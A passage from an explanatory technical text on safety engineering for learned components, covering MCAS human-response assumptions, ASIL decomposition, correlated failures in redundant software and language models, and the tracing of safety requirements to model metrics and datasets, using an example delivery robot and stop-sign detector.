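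Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it had not simulated the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to find the right procedure while these warnings were going off.

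Three crews faced the fault, and each responded differently:

- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the captain switched off the electric trim, switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. The crew landed safely.
- On the same aircraft's next flight, another crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed.
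- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the recorded data suggest that the crew switched off the electric trim while the nose was still too low, and switched it on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect the pilots' responses. It also criticised the certification process because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, but gave no clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts. In an accompanying statement, the NTSB said that its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. Its criticism concerns how the safety requirement was allocated, and would apply even if a better-trained crew could have saved either aircraft.

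Boeing's redesign moved part of the requirement from the pilots to a monitor. An FAA official told Congress that the redesigned MCAS could not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and could operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved (Shepardson, 2019). The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 on the Ethiopian one, so the comparison would have blocked MCAS on all three. The comparison would not detect an error if both sensors were wrong by the same amount.

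An auditor can learn from this case what to ask about any requirement that a person has to meet:

- What will the person see and hear at that moment, including every other alarm that the same fault sets off?
- How much time do they have, and how long did people take in tests when they were not expecting the fault?
- How often did those people respond correctly, and does the risk budget use that figure?
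- What happens if the person does nothing, or does the wrong thing?

There may be no good way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular system design. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, found no method for doing this. The NTSB thought it likely that better methods had appeared since, but said that certification did not commonly use or require them.

Response time alone can be enough to reject an allocation. Suppose engineers rely on a remote operator to drive a robot off a crossing. If operators take 10 seconds to respond and a car can arrive in 6, the engineers need another solution, however conscientious the operators are.

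### Splitting an integrity level between components

In road vehicles, engineers can divide an integrity level as well as budget a failure rate. The functional safety standard ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ASIL A, the least demanding, to ASIL D. Requirements graded QM (quality management) need only ordinary quality control. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explains that engineers give an ASIL to each top-level safety goal, and the requirements derived from that goal inherit it. A requirement that serves several goals takes the highest of their levels. A single ASIL D goal can therefore impose that level on a long chain of components.

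ASIL decomposition allows engineers to assign a requirement to two elements and develop each to a lower level. For example, they may split ASIL D into B(D) and B(D), where the letter in brackets is the original level. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, the elements must be redundant, meaning each can satisfy the original requirement alone, and sufficiently independent.

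If the robot's makers borrowed the car industry's rule, they could not apply it to the camera and the detector, because neither can report a pedestrian without the other. Nor could they apply it to the detector and the scanner, because the scanner has a range of 2.5 m and the requirement is to report pedestrians at up to 5 m. A scanner that had a range of 5 m and could tell people from lamp posts would meet the first condition, but the engineers would still have to show that it was independent.

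An ASIL has no failure rate attached, so engineers cannot multiply two B ratings to obtain a D. The decomposition rule allows less rigour on each element because one element can compensate for a fault in the other. If a single fault can disable both, the engineers have reduced the rigour and gained little protection from the second element.

Views differ on when to apply the rule. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) recommends that engineers decompose requirements as early as possible, preferably while defining the vehicle's safety functions. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes earlier work in which the system checks during operation whether its redundant subsystems are independent and diverse.

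Developers of learned components have reason to want such a split, since two modest detectors may be easier to build than one excellent one. Morikawa and Matsubara consider three or more redundant learned components, which might use different kinds of input, or different models, training data and development teams. They suggest that if the components work independently, engineers could treat simultaneous wrong outputs from three of them as a fault that needs no further safety measures. They know of no method other than ASIL decomposition for lowering a learned component's level after the hazard analysis.

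### Why separately built components fail together

Building two components separately does not make their failures independent. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why for conventional software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagine a large population of programmers who each write a program to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of these programs that fail on x, so it measures how difficult the input is.

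Choose one program at random. Its average probability of failure, p, is the mean of θ(x) over the inputs that occur in use. Now choose a second program independently. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². The probability that both fail on a random input is the mean of θ(x)². The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, which gives

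P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability of joint failure if the programs fail independently. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs. A variance cannot be negative, so joint failure is at least as likely as it would be under independence. The two probabilities are equal only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise, joint failure is more likely even if the programmers never communicate or copy from one another, because they find the same inputs hard.

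Suppose the robot has two detectors from such a population and each fails on one input in 10,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on one input in 100 million. Suppose instead that every failure falls within the hardest 1% of inputs, such as pictures taken against a low sun. Each detector then fails on one in 100 of those inputs. If the failures are independent within that group, both detectors fail on one in 10,000 of the hard inputs, or one in a million of all inputs, which is 100 times the rate under full independence.

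The result depends heavily on how concentrated the failures are:

| Share of inputs that contains all the failures | Each detector's failure rate on those inputs | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 0.01% | Every input | 100 |

If the inputs are the times when the robot has to stop, its budget allows 5 missed pedestrians per million inputs. Two detectors together stay within that budget in the second row but go over it in the third. In the last row, the second detector catches no pedestrians that the first one misses. Each detector's own failure rate is the same in all four rows, so an auditor who sees only those rates cannot tell which row applies.

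The formula gives an average over pairs of programs drawn from one population. A particular pair can do better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee also had little data on how difficulty varies in practice.

Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, and John Knight tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

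Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, about 126 such cases would be expected. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. To decide whether three points lay on a straight line, programmers checked the angle between them and forgot that it could be 180 degrees as well as zero. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and the first failed in every case where the second did. The researchers did not blame the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment.

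Knight and Leveson studied one small application, mostly with inexperienced programmers, and they state that the result may not extend to other programs. They conclude that redundant software may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless.

Language models also often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so buying two highly accurate models from separate suppliers may provide less diversity than it appears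 to.

This affects monitors too. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

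Having models vote does not necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4%, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and failed independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

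These figures come from language models answering questions, so they should not be used in a budget for pedestrian detectors. They also measure different things. The 60% in Kim and colleagues' study applies only to cases where both models are wrong, and does not measure how often that happens. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two by taking all pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong and counting those in which both models give the same wrong answer. A budget for two detectors that either report a pedestrian or miss one requires the rate at which both miss.

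Engineers can reduce that rate by choosing components that tend to fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions that teams deliberately develop by different methods, and shows that this makes simultaneous failure less likely. With two methods, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures whether inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. The covariance can be negative, in which case the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

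A second camera-based detector from another team may well miss people in the same low sun. A laser scanner provides its own light, so the sun's position should affect it less, though black clothing may affect it more. If the detector missed people only because of low sun and the scanner missed them only because of black clothing, both would miss the same person only when that person wore black against a low sun. The engineers could stage that situation and test both components in it.

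## Writing requirements that a learned component can be tested against

The delivery robot's detector has to report pedestrians up to 5 m away within 0.2 s, and its risk budget allows it to miss 5 in a million. This is a component-level requirement, because it states what the learned component must deliver to the rest of the system. Developers train the model on labelled pictures and measure properties such as recall, the share of real pedestrians that the model finds. Requirements on these properties are model-level requirements. An auditor has to ask whether a model that meets them would also meet the component-level requirement.

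Published work often does not explain how a learned component's performance requirements follow from the system's safety requirements. *The Missing Link* criticises proposed safety cases for perception components because they lack an argument connecting the two. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) reviews earlier studies, including *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020), and finds target figures with little explanation of how they follow from safety objectives.

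### Why "detect pedestrians" has no complete specification

The functional safety standard ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify a component's safety requirements completely and check each design step against them. Salay and Czarnecki argue that this assumption fails for human categories such as "pedestrian", which people can only partly define by rules and otherwise learn from examples. People also apply categories inconsistently. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average matched only 81% of their earlier labels.

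A training set cannot replace the missing specification, because a specification also covers inputs that are not in the training set. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that about half of the standard's verification and testing methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them, do not apply to software without a specification, even if people can read the software.

Their first remedy is to avoid machine learning where they can. Engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" completely, and a component that detects every obstacle also detects every pedestrian. The same reasoning applies to the robot's laser scanner. The remedy fails when the system has to tell people from other obstacles, for example when a car must choose which of two things to hit.

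For those cases, Salay and Czarnecki propose a partial specification, a formal constraint that every output must satisfy even though it does not settle what every output should be. It can take several forms:

- A sufficient condition identifies some inputs that definitely belong to the category. Anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is a pedestrian. A person in a wheelchair does not meet this condition but is still a pedestrian.
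- A necessary condition excludes some inputs. A pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, so anything taller is something else.
- An invariant is a change to the input that should leave the output the same. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian after moving one pixel to the right, or when it snows.
- A constraint from context uses the surroundings. A human figure in a shop window may be a mannequin.

Developers can use these constraints to find gaps in their data, choose a type of model, guide its training, verify the result and check its outputs in operation. If the robot's detector reports a pedestrian in a picture but misses them when the developers brighten the same picture slightly, the developers have found a fault without having to define "pedestrian".

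The constraints also have exceptions. Salay and Czarnecki say their example conditions hold only with high likelihood. A person on stilts would break the height rule, so if the robot discarded every detection taller than 8 feet, it would ignore that person. The sufficient condition also defines a pedestrian in terms of legs, arms and heads, which are no easier to specify than a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a jointed outline of a body that software can fit to the pixels, although developers still have to train part of that outline from examples.

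A detector that never reports anyone satisfies every invariant, because its output never changes. It also satisfies the height rule, because it never reports anything over 8 feet tall. It would fail only the sufficient condition. Developers therefore need to specify both how often the detector must be right and which constraints it must obey.

### AMLAS and its second stage

AMLAS, the University of York's method for learned components, divides the work into six stages:

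1. Define the component's role and surroundings, and identify the safety requirements allocated to it.
2. Translate those requirements into requirements on the model, and justify the translation.
3. Derive requirements for the data, then collect and check it.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the model on inputs that it did not meet in training.
6. Integrate the model and check that the system-level safety requirements still hold.

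Each stage comes with a pattern for one part of the safety argument, and the developers fill in that pattern with their own evidence. They may have to return to an earlier stage. For instance, if verification shows that the detector fails in fog, they may have to revise the second-stage requirements and collect more foggy pictures.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that has to detect stop signs. In the first stage, they ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable and how many signs the car would meet in that distance. The camera photographs each sign many times as the car approaches, so they also consider how many of those frames the detector has to get right and how far away the car must begin to brake. They arrive at three component-level requirements:

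- Detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m.
- Report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
- Place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

In the second stage, AMLAS calls for at least two types of model-level requirement. A performance requirement sets how well the model must do, which for the stop signs is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines recall, precision (the share of reported signs that are real) and how closely the boxes the model draws match the signs. A robustness requirement sets the conditions under which the model must maintain that performance. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations, so the developers also have to decide which to test.

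The developers then validate the requirements. They can ask experts to review them, or simulate a car whose detector meets them and check whether the car behaves safely. The simulation can reveal a bad requirement before anyone trains a model to meet it.

The stop-sign example shows why the translation needs its own justification. Well-drawn boxes can offset missed signs in a combined score, so a score of 0.90 does not guarantee detection in 95% of frames. A well-drawn box also does not guarantee an accurate position. Developers usually score a box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. A box that lies inside the correct one and is 10% too small in each direction scores 0.81, which is a close match. But if the car judges distance from the size of the box, it will place a sign that is 80 m away at 89 m, an error of 9 m when the requirement allows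 1.2 m. Paterson and colleagues require developers to show that their chosen threshold satisfies all three component-level requirements, and they warn that a single value is rarely enough to define safe performance.

System requirements sometimes need little translation to apply to a learned component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error. In its example, a learned controller alone drives a simulated delivery vehicle, so the system's requirements apply directly to the model. The vehicle must reach its destination with a probability of at least 0.6 and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Such requirements still need careful wording. Another requirement is that the vehicle will avoid hitting the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1". This presumably limits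 the probability of a collision to 0.1, but a literal reader could take 0.1 as the probability of avoiding one.

### From leaving a lane to four figures for a model

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces a safety requirement from a whole car down to a learned component. The car is 1.8 m wide and drives at 31 m/s (69 mph) in a motorway lane 3.7 m wide. The learned component finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

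| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole system | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million) per hour |
| Perception | The car's estimated sideways position is out by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row. The chance of breaking this limit is at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker extrapolates from old detections for no more than 0.94 s |
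| Learned component | Four requirements limit position errors, false detections, missed markings and how long errors persist |
| Model | Accuracy is at least 0.889, recall is above 0.910, precision is above 0.995, and the mean squared position error of correct detections is below "0.66 m" |

Accuracy is the share of all the model's decisions that are correct, including decisions that no marking is present.

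The case study also shows why an ordinary requirement would not be enough. Shahbeigi and colleagues give the example of a requirement that the detector output the detected lane positions when markings are visible. A detector that always put the lane in the wrong place could satisfy it. They propose a template with more fields, which the robot's engineers might fill in as follows.

| Field, in order | What it states | The robot's detector |
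|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD that the requirement covers | On dry pavements in daylight, |
| Condition | The situation that triggers the requirement | when a pedestrian comes within 5 m, |
| Metric | A measurable quantity linked to the model's output | the delay before the detector reports them |
| "SHALL", relation and acceptance criterion | The limit on that quantity | SHALL not exceed 0.2 s, |
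| Input number | The frame or sequence over which developers measure it | over all the pictures of one approach, |
| Probability of failure | How often the component may break the limit | in all but 5 of a million approaches, |
| Confidence | How certain the developers must be | with 95% confidence. |

The input number helps separate a detector that misses one frame in ten at random from one that never detects one pedestrian in ten. Both have a recall of 0.9, but only the second is likely to cause a collision. The confidence field is less clear. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe it both as how often the condition must hold and as a reflection of uncertainty about the requirement. These are different quantities, and the researchers leave the details to later work.

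They handle robustness by dividing the ODD into smaller domains, such as sunny and rainy conditions, and attaching performance requirements to each, rather than by writing separate robustness requirements as in AMLAS. The developers add domains until together they cover everything in the ODD that could affect the model, such as road surface quality, and record what they left out, which might include air temperature. The four figures in the case study apply only to the first of these domains.

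### Checking the lane-centring arithmetic

Shahbeigi and colleagues give a reason for each link in the chain but leave the full derivations to a later paper. The calculations below are therefore a reconstruction, and the full derivations may resolve some of the problems.

The accuracy requirement starts from a limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the probability that errors persist through 143 frames. Errors in neighbouring frames are related, so Shahbeigi and colleagues use what they call a conservative model, in which an initial error rate p grows by 5% from frame to frame. Multiplying the 143 probabilities together reproduces their result:

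p × (p × 1.05) × (p × 1.05²) × … × (p × 1.05¹⁴²) = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The solution is p = 0.027, or an accuracy of 0.973. However, the factors exceed 1 after about 75 frames, and the last is 27.5. Factors above 1 can't be probabilities, so their product isn't one either. If the factors are capped at 1, the same limit allows p = 0.24, so the mistake makes the requirement stricter.

The corrected model is still not clearly conservative. The car's limits of 0.94 s and 94 frames imply 100 frames a second, so the car moves only 31 cm between frames. If the detector fails on worn paint in one frame, it will probably fail in the next. Yet with p = 0.027, the model gives the second frame an error probability of only 0.028. Shahbeigi and colleagues report no measurements to support the 5% growth rate.

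The assumption about how errors persist determines the answer almost entirely:

| Assumption about errors over 143 frames | Error rate that the limit allows in a single frame |
|---|---|
| Each frame is independent | 0.86 |
| The error rate grows by 5% a frame and stops at 1 | 0.24 |
| The error rate grows by 5% a frame without a ceiling | 0.027 |
| All 143 frames are right or wrong together | 0.0000000006 |

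If errors in different frames are independent, a detector could be wrong in 86% of frames and still satisfy the limit, but under the last row's assumptions no realistic detector could satisfy it. A developer cannot tell from accuracy alone which row applies, and would have to measure how long real errors last. The component-level requirements limit how long errors can last, so testing the model's accuracy cannot replace testing the component on continuous video.

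Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that some errors fall outside their model. A blind spot can make the detector fail every time it receives a certain input, and they say developers must remove such faults even if the average error rate is low. If validation reveals a repeatable failure, the developers must go through the safety process again.

Other figures in the chain raise further questions.

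**The limit on undetected frames uses a different assumption.** The component must detect a marking at least once in any 94 consecutive frames. From this, Shahbeigi and colleagues derive a limit of 0.798 on the fraction of frames without a detection. That figure is consistent with treating misses as independent between frames, since 0.798 to the power of 94 is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The uncapped growth model would have given a limit of 0.083. An auditor would have to ask why errors are assumed to persist across frames in one calculation but not in the other.

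**The accuracy requirement is weaker than the calculated limit.** An accuracy of 0.889 allows a frame error rate of 0.111, about four times the calculated limit of 0.027. Putting 0.111 into the published growth model gives about 4 × 10⁷⁸, which is not a valid probability. Shahbeigi and colleagues attribute the relaxation to architectural mitigations and offline validation results, which they do not specify. If another component compensates for the extra errors, the engineers have allocated part of the requirement to that component, which then needs its own requirement and tests.

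**Recall of 0.910 does not guarantee the error limit.** The researchers derive the required recall and precision from the limits of 0.798 on undetected frames and 0.027 on errors. But if markings are visible in 90% of frames, a recall of 0.910 allows the model to miss them in 8.1% of all frames, three times the limit on all errors. That recall can meet the error limit only if markings appear in less than about 30% of frames.

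**The position limit has the wrong unit.** Mean squared error is an average of squared distances, so it is measured in square metres. A limit of 0.66 m² permits a typical error of 0.81 m (the square root of 0.66), but the perception requirement allows only 0.66 m, and a centred car has only 0.95 m of lane on either side. Keeping the typical error to 0.66 m would require a limit of 0.44 m². Even then, one detection in ten could be 2 m out if the others were perfect, because the mean squared error would be only 0.40 m².

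**The time period is unclear.** The perception requirement limits failures per hour, but the calculation applies 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to a single run of 143 frames. An hour contains about 2,500 such runs even if none overlap. If each had a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the hourly probability would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 150 times the limit for the whole car. If 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the hourly limit, the limit for each run must be much smaller. The accuracy figure would barely change, because dividing the limit by all 360,000 frames in an hour lowers p in the published model only from 0.027 to 0.025.

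### An aviation derivation with its steps shown

Pai derives a recall requirement that an auditor can recalculate. Aviation safety assessments set numerical failure limits for hardware but assign software only an integrity level. Pai expects regulators to require numerical limits for learned components too, and calculates one for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign.

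The safety assessment allows the learned component to miss a sign with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. The component examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least 6, so it misses the sign only if the model misses it in at least 7. If the model misses the sign in each image with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ for 7 or more misses. This is within the limit, so Pai requires a recall of at least 0.9. This leaves some margin, because the limit allows a miss rate of up to about 0.124 per image.

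Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirement as long as nobody relies on that assumption for verification, and he requires tests on realistic sequences. He also claims that the requirements meet the safety objective by construction.

That claim holds only if the independence assumption does. Suppose one sign in 100 is so faded that the model misses it in all 12 images, and the model misses the other signs in 9% of images. Its overall recall is still 0.9, but the component misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit. The model would pass its recall test, but the component would fail the requirement from which Pai derived that test, so developers need to test both the model and the component. Pai also leaves false alarms for later work and says that this makes the present requirements too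 optimistic.

### Human performance and danger as yardsticks

A derivation needs a tolerable failure rate. If developers have no agreed figure, they can use human performance instead. Paterson and colleagues suggest comparing the number of stop signs the system misses with the number a careful and competent driver would miss. Developers can also base robustness requirements on human vision. Pai describes work by Hu and colleagues (2022), who identify changes to an image that do not affect human vision and require a machine to cope with them too. For the robot, the developers could add rain to pictures of pedestrians until volunteers began to miss people, and require the detector to find everyone in any lighter rain. This gives an invariant such as "rain makes no difference" a measured limit.

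One objection is that people see poorly in some conditions that matter. If volunteers cannot find a pedestrian in a black coat at dusk, the rule allows the detector to miss that person too, even though the vehicle could slow down or use another sensor. Drivers also slow down when they can barely see the road, while a detector that matches their recall on still pictures may feed a planner that keeps going at full speed. Matching human vision in one component therefore does not make the whole vehicle as safe as a human driver.

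Developers can instead weight errors by the danger they create. Recall counts all misses equally, but Shahbeigi and colleagues point out that missing a pedestrian on the pavement may create little risk, while missing one in the car's path could kill them. In lane detection, they consider a false marking more dangerous if it is closer than the real one than if it is further away. Shahbeigi and Hawkins note that the surroundings also affect risk, since missing a speed-limit sign is riskier on a busy motorway than on an empty one.

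Suppose the robot's developers test two detectors on 1,000 pedestrians. The first misses 20 people, all on the far side of the road. The second misses 10, all directly ahead. The second has better recall, 0.99 against 0.98, but the first is safer for this robot. If a miss directly ahead counts as 1 and a miss on the far side as 0.01, the first detector scores 0.2 and the second scores 10, where lower is better.

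Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) concerns hazards that arise even when nothing has malfunctioned. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) sets requirements that limit uncertainty about an object's state, such as its position, using a model of collision severity, and uncertainty about whether the object exists, using a Bayesian model. It then divides the requirements among components using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a total according to each member's contribution.

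The scoring weights depend on assumptions about the rest of the system. A pedestrian on the far pavement is low-risk only while the robot stays on its own side of the road, so if the engineers change the planner to cross roads more often, they also have to change the weights and reassess the detector. The pedestrian may also step into the road a second later, and if the low weight has led the detector to ignore distant people, it may detect them too late.

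A weighted total can also hide which errors a detector makes. With the weights above, 100 distant misses add as much to the total as one person missed directly ahead. Shahbeigi and colleagues set separate requirements for missed and false detections, and use the danger of each type of error to decide how strict its threshold should be and where to concentrate validation.

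## Tracing safety requirements to training and test data

A learned component infers its rules from data, as Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) explain in *Automotive Perception Software Development*. The delivery robot's detector works this way, while its planner follows rules that an engineer wrote. When developers decide which pictures to collect and how to label them, they do part of what engineers do in the detailed design of ordinary software. If no training picture shows a wheelchair, the detector may miss everyone who uses one, and reading the code won't reveal that fault.

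Safety requirements have to cover the data. A dataset requirement states what the pictures and labels must be like for the model to meet its own requirements.

### The links that ISO/PAS 8800 requires

The car industry's main guidance on this is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and extends the standards for functional safety and for safety of the intended functionality. It mainly gives principles for building a safety argument for each project, and sets no minimum recall for models or minimum number of images for datasets. ISO explains that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the product or the process.

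It does require certain links. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists them:

- Each AI safety requirement must trace either to something outside the AI system (a safety requirement allocated to it, an assumption or a critical scenario) or to a possible cause of a functional insufficiency, which is a limit on what the system can do even when nothing is broken.
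- Each dataset requirement must trace to the AI safety requirements.

Developers must also justify that the AI safety requirements are reasonable, and analyse the dataset for shortcomings that could break them. For the robot, one chain of links might look like this:

- Allocated requirement: The detector reports pedestrians up to 5 m away within 0.2 s.
- Possible cause of failure: A low sun behind the pedestrian washes out the picture.
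- AI safety requirement: The detector meets the same limits when the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon.
- Dataset requirement: The training and test sets each contain at least 2,000 pictures of pedestrians against a sun that low.

The figure of 2,000 still needs its own justification.

ISO already lists the 2024 document as due for revision. It abandoned one proposed successor, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, on 16 March 2026. On 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 covers definitions, Part 2 covers general requirements, and later parts are to cover specific methods such as machine learning. In June, ISO began a technical report on applying the 2024 document to particular uses, and another, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The current projects are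 all at an early stage, so developers still have to work from the 2024 text.

### The stop-sign example, down to the pictures

Hawkins's guide for BSI, the British standards body, uses the same stop-sign detector as Paterson and colleagues and traces the requirements to the dataset. SR stands for a safety requirement on the component, and MLR for a machine learning requirement on the model.

| Label | Requirement |
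|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 m |
| SR2 | Where there is no stop sign, "not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" |
| SR3 | Detect stop signs within 1.2 m of their true position |
| MLR1 | Achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs |
| MLR2 | Satisfy MLR1 over every range in the robustness table |

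The robustness table lists six features of the surroundings:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

Hawkins derives five data requirements from MLR1 and MLR2. The developers in the example start with about 52,000 images taken on German roads, covering 43 classes of sign, and set aside 20% of each class for internal testing.

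| Data requirement | What the developers did |
|---|---|
| DR1 (relevance): The images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera | Used a different camera with comparable performance and identical resolution |
| DR2 (relevance): All signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | Removed German signs that do not apply in the UK |
| DR3 (accuracy): Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the labelling staff and checked a random sample of boxes |
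| DR4 (balance): There are equal numbers of samples for every sign in the UK regulations | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs |
| DR5 (completeness): The samples represent every viable combination of the features in the robustness table | Found too little heavy rain, and added synthetic rain, fog and glare |

### Auditing the stop-sign chain

Hawkins presents the example as one pass through a process that developers would repeat many times, so some gaps are to be expected. The calculations below are checks that an auditor could make from the published figures, and are not Hawkins's own.

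**Meeting the average precision required by MLR1 does not guarantee that a detector meets SR1.** To calculate average precision, developers gradually lower the model's confidence threshold for reporting a sign, plot precision against recall, and measure the area under the curve. Suppose a detector makes no false reports until it has found 90% of the signs, and never finds the rest. Its average precision is 1 × 0.90 = 0.90, which satisfies MLR1. If each frame contains one sign, the detector misses the sign in 10% of frames, but SR1 allows only 5%.

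Raising the threshold to 0.95 would help, because the area cannot exceed the detector's highest recall. But the detector might reach that recall only at a setting that produces too many false reports to meet SR2. The developers would do better to choose the setting the car will use and test SR1 and SR2 directly at that setting.

**The proposed validation tests the wrong implication.** To connect MLR1 with SR3, Hawkins asks developers to show that any box that fails the score also breaks the 1.2 m limit. The safety argument needs them to show that any box that breaks the 1.2 m limit also fails the score. Otherwise, a model could satisfy MLR1 and still put signs in the wrong place.

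Hawkins presumably intends SR2 to require the detector to report nothing in more than 99% of frames without a stop sign, but a literal reader could conclude that SR2 forbids only false reports made with more than 99% confidence.

Whether the dataset can meet DR5 depends on which combinations of features count as "viable". Hawkins defines completeness as having the features present for all classes of sign. The table gives 1,728 combinations for each of 43 classes, or 74,304 in total, so the 52,000 images could not cover them all even with only one image for each.

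If developers exclude glare in the dark, 55,728 cases remain, which is still more than the number of images. If they also exclude glare in medium or high fog, 37,152 remain, or about 1.4 images per case. Whether the dataset can satisfy DR5 therefore depends on which combinations the developers exclude. Each exclusion assumes that the combination does not occur, which is doubtful for glare in the dark because headlights cause glare at night.

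Deleting German signs can satisfy DR2, but it does not add any missing British signs, and DR4 requires every sign in the UK regulations, including any that Germany does not use. Merging the wildlife warnings also changes DR4. That may be harmless if the car responds to all of them in the same way, but the developers should then rewrite the requirement and give that reason.

Germans also drive on the right, so most of their signs stand on the right, and a model that has learned this pattern may do worse in Britain. DR1 could cover this difference, since the vehicle's camera will photograph British roads, but the recorded check concerns only the camera's performance and resolution. It omits the camera's mounting position, which Hawkins gives as an example of what DR1 includes.

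**DR3 sets no upper limit on the size of a box**, so a box around the whole picture would satisfy it by containing the whole sign. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, does set a limit. Each box must contain the whole pedestrian and be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would. SMIRK's developers generate their pictures in a simulator, which records the exact position of each pedestrian.

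Even a 10% limit may be too loose for the stop signs if the car estimates distance only from the size of the box. Estimating the distance to a sign 80 m away to within 1.2 m would require a box size accurate to about 1.5%, which is less than half a pixel for a sign 30 pixels wide. No labeller could reliably draw a box that accurately, so the engineers would need another way to measure distance.

### Balanced training data and realistic test data

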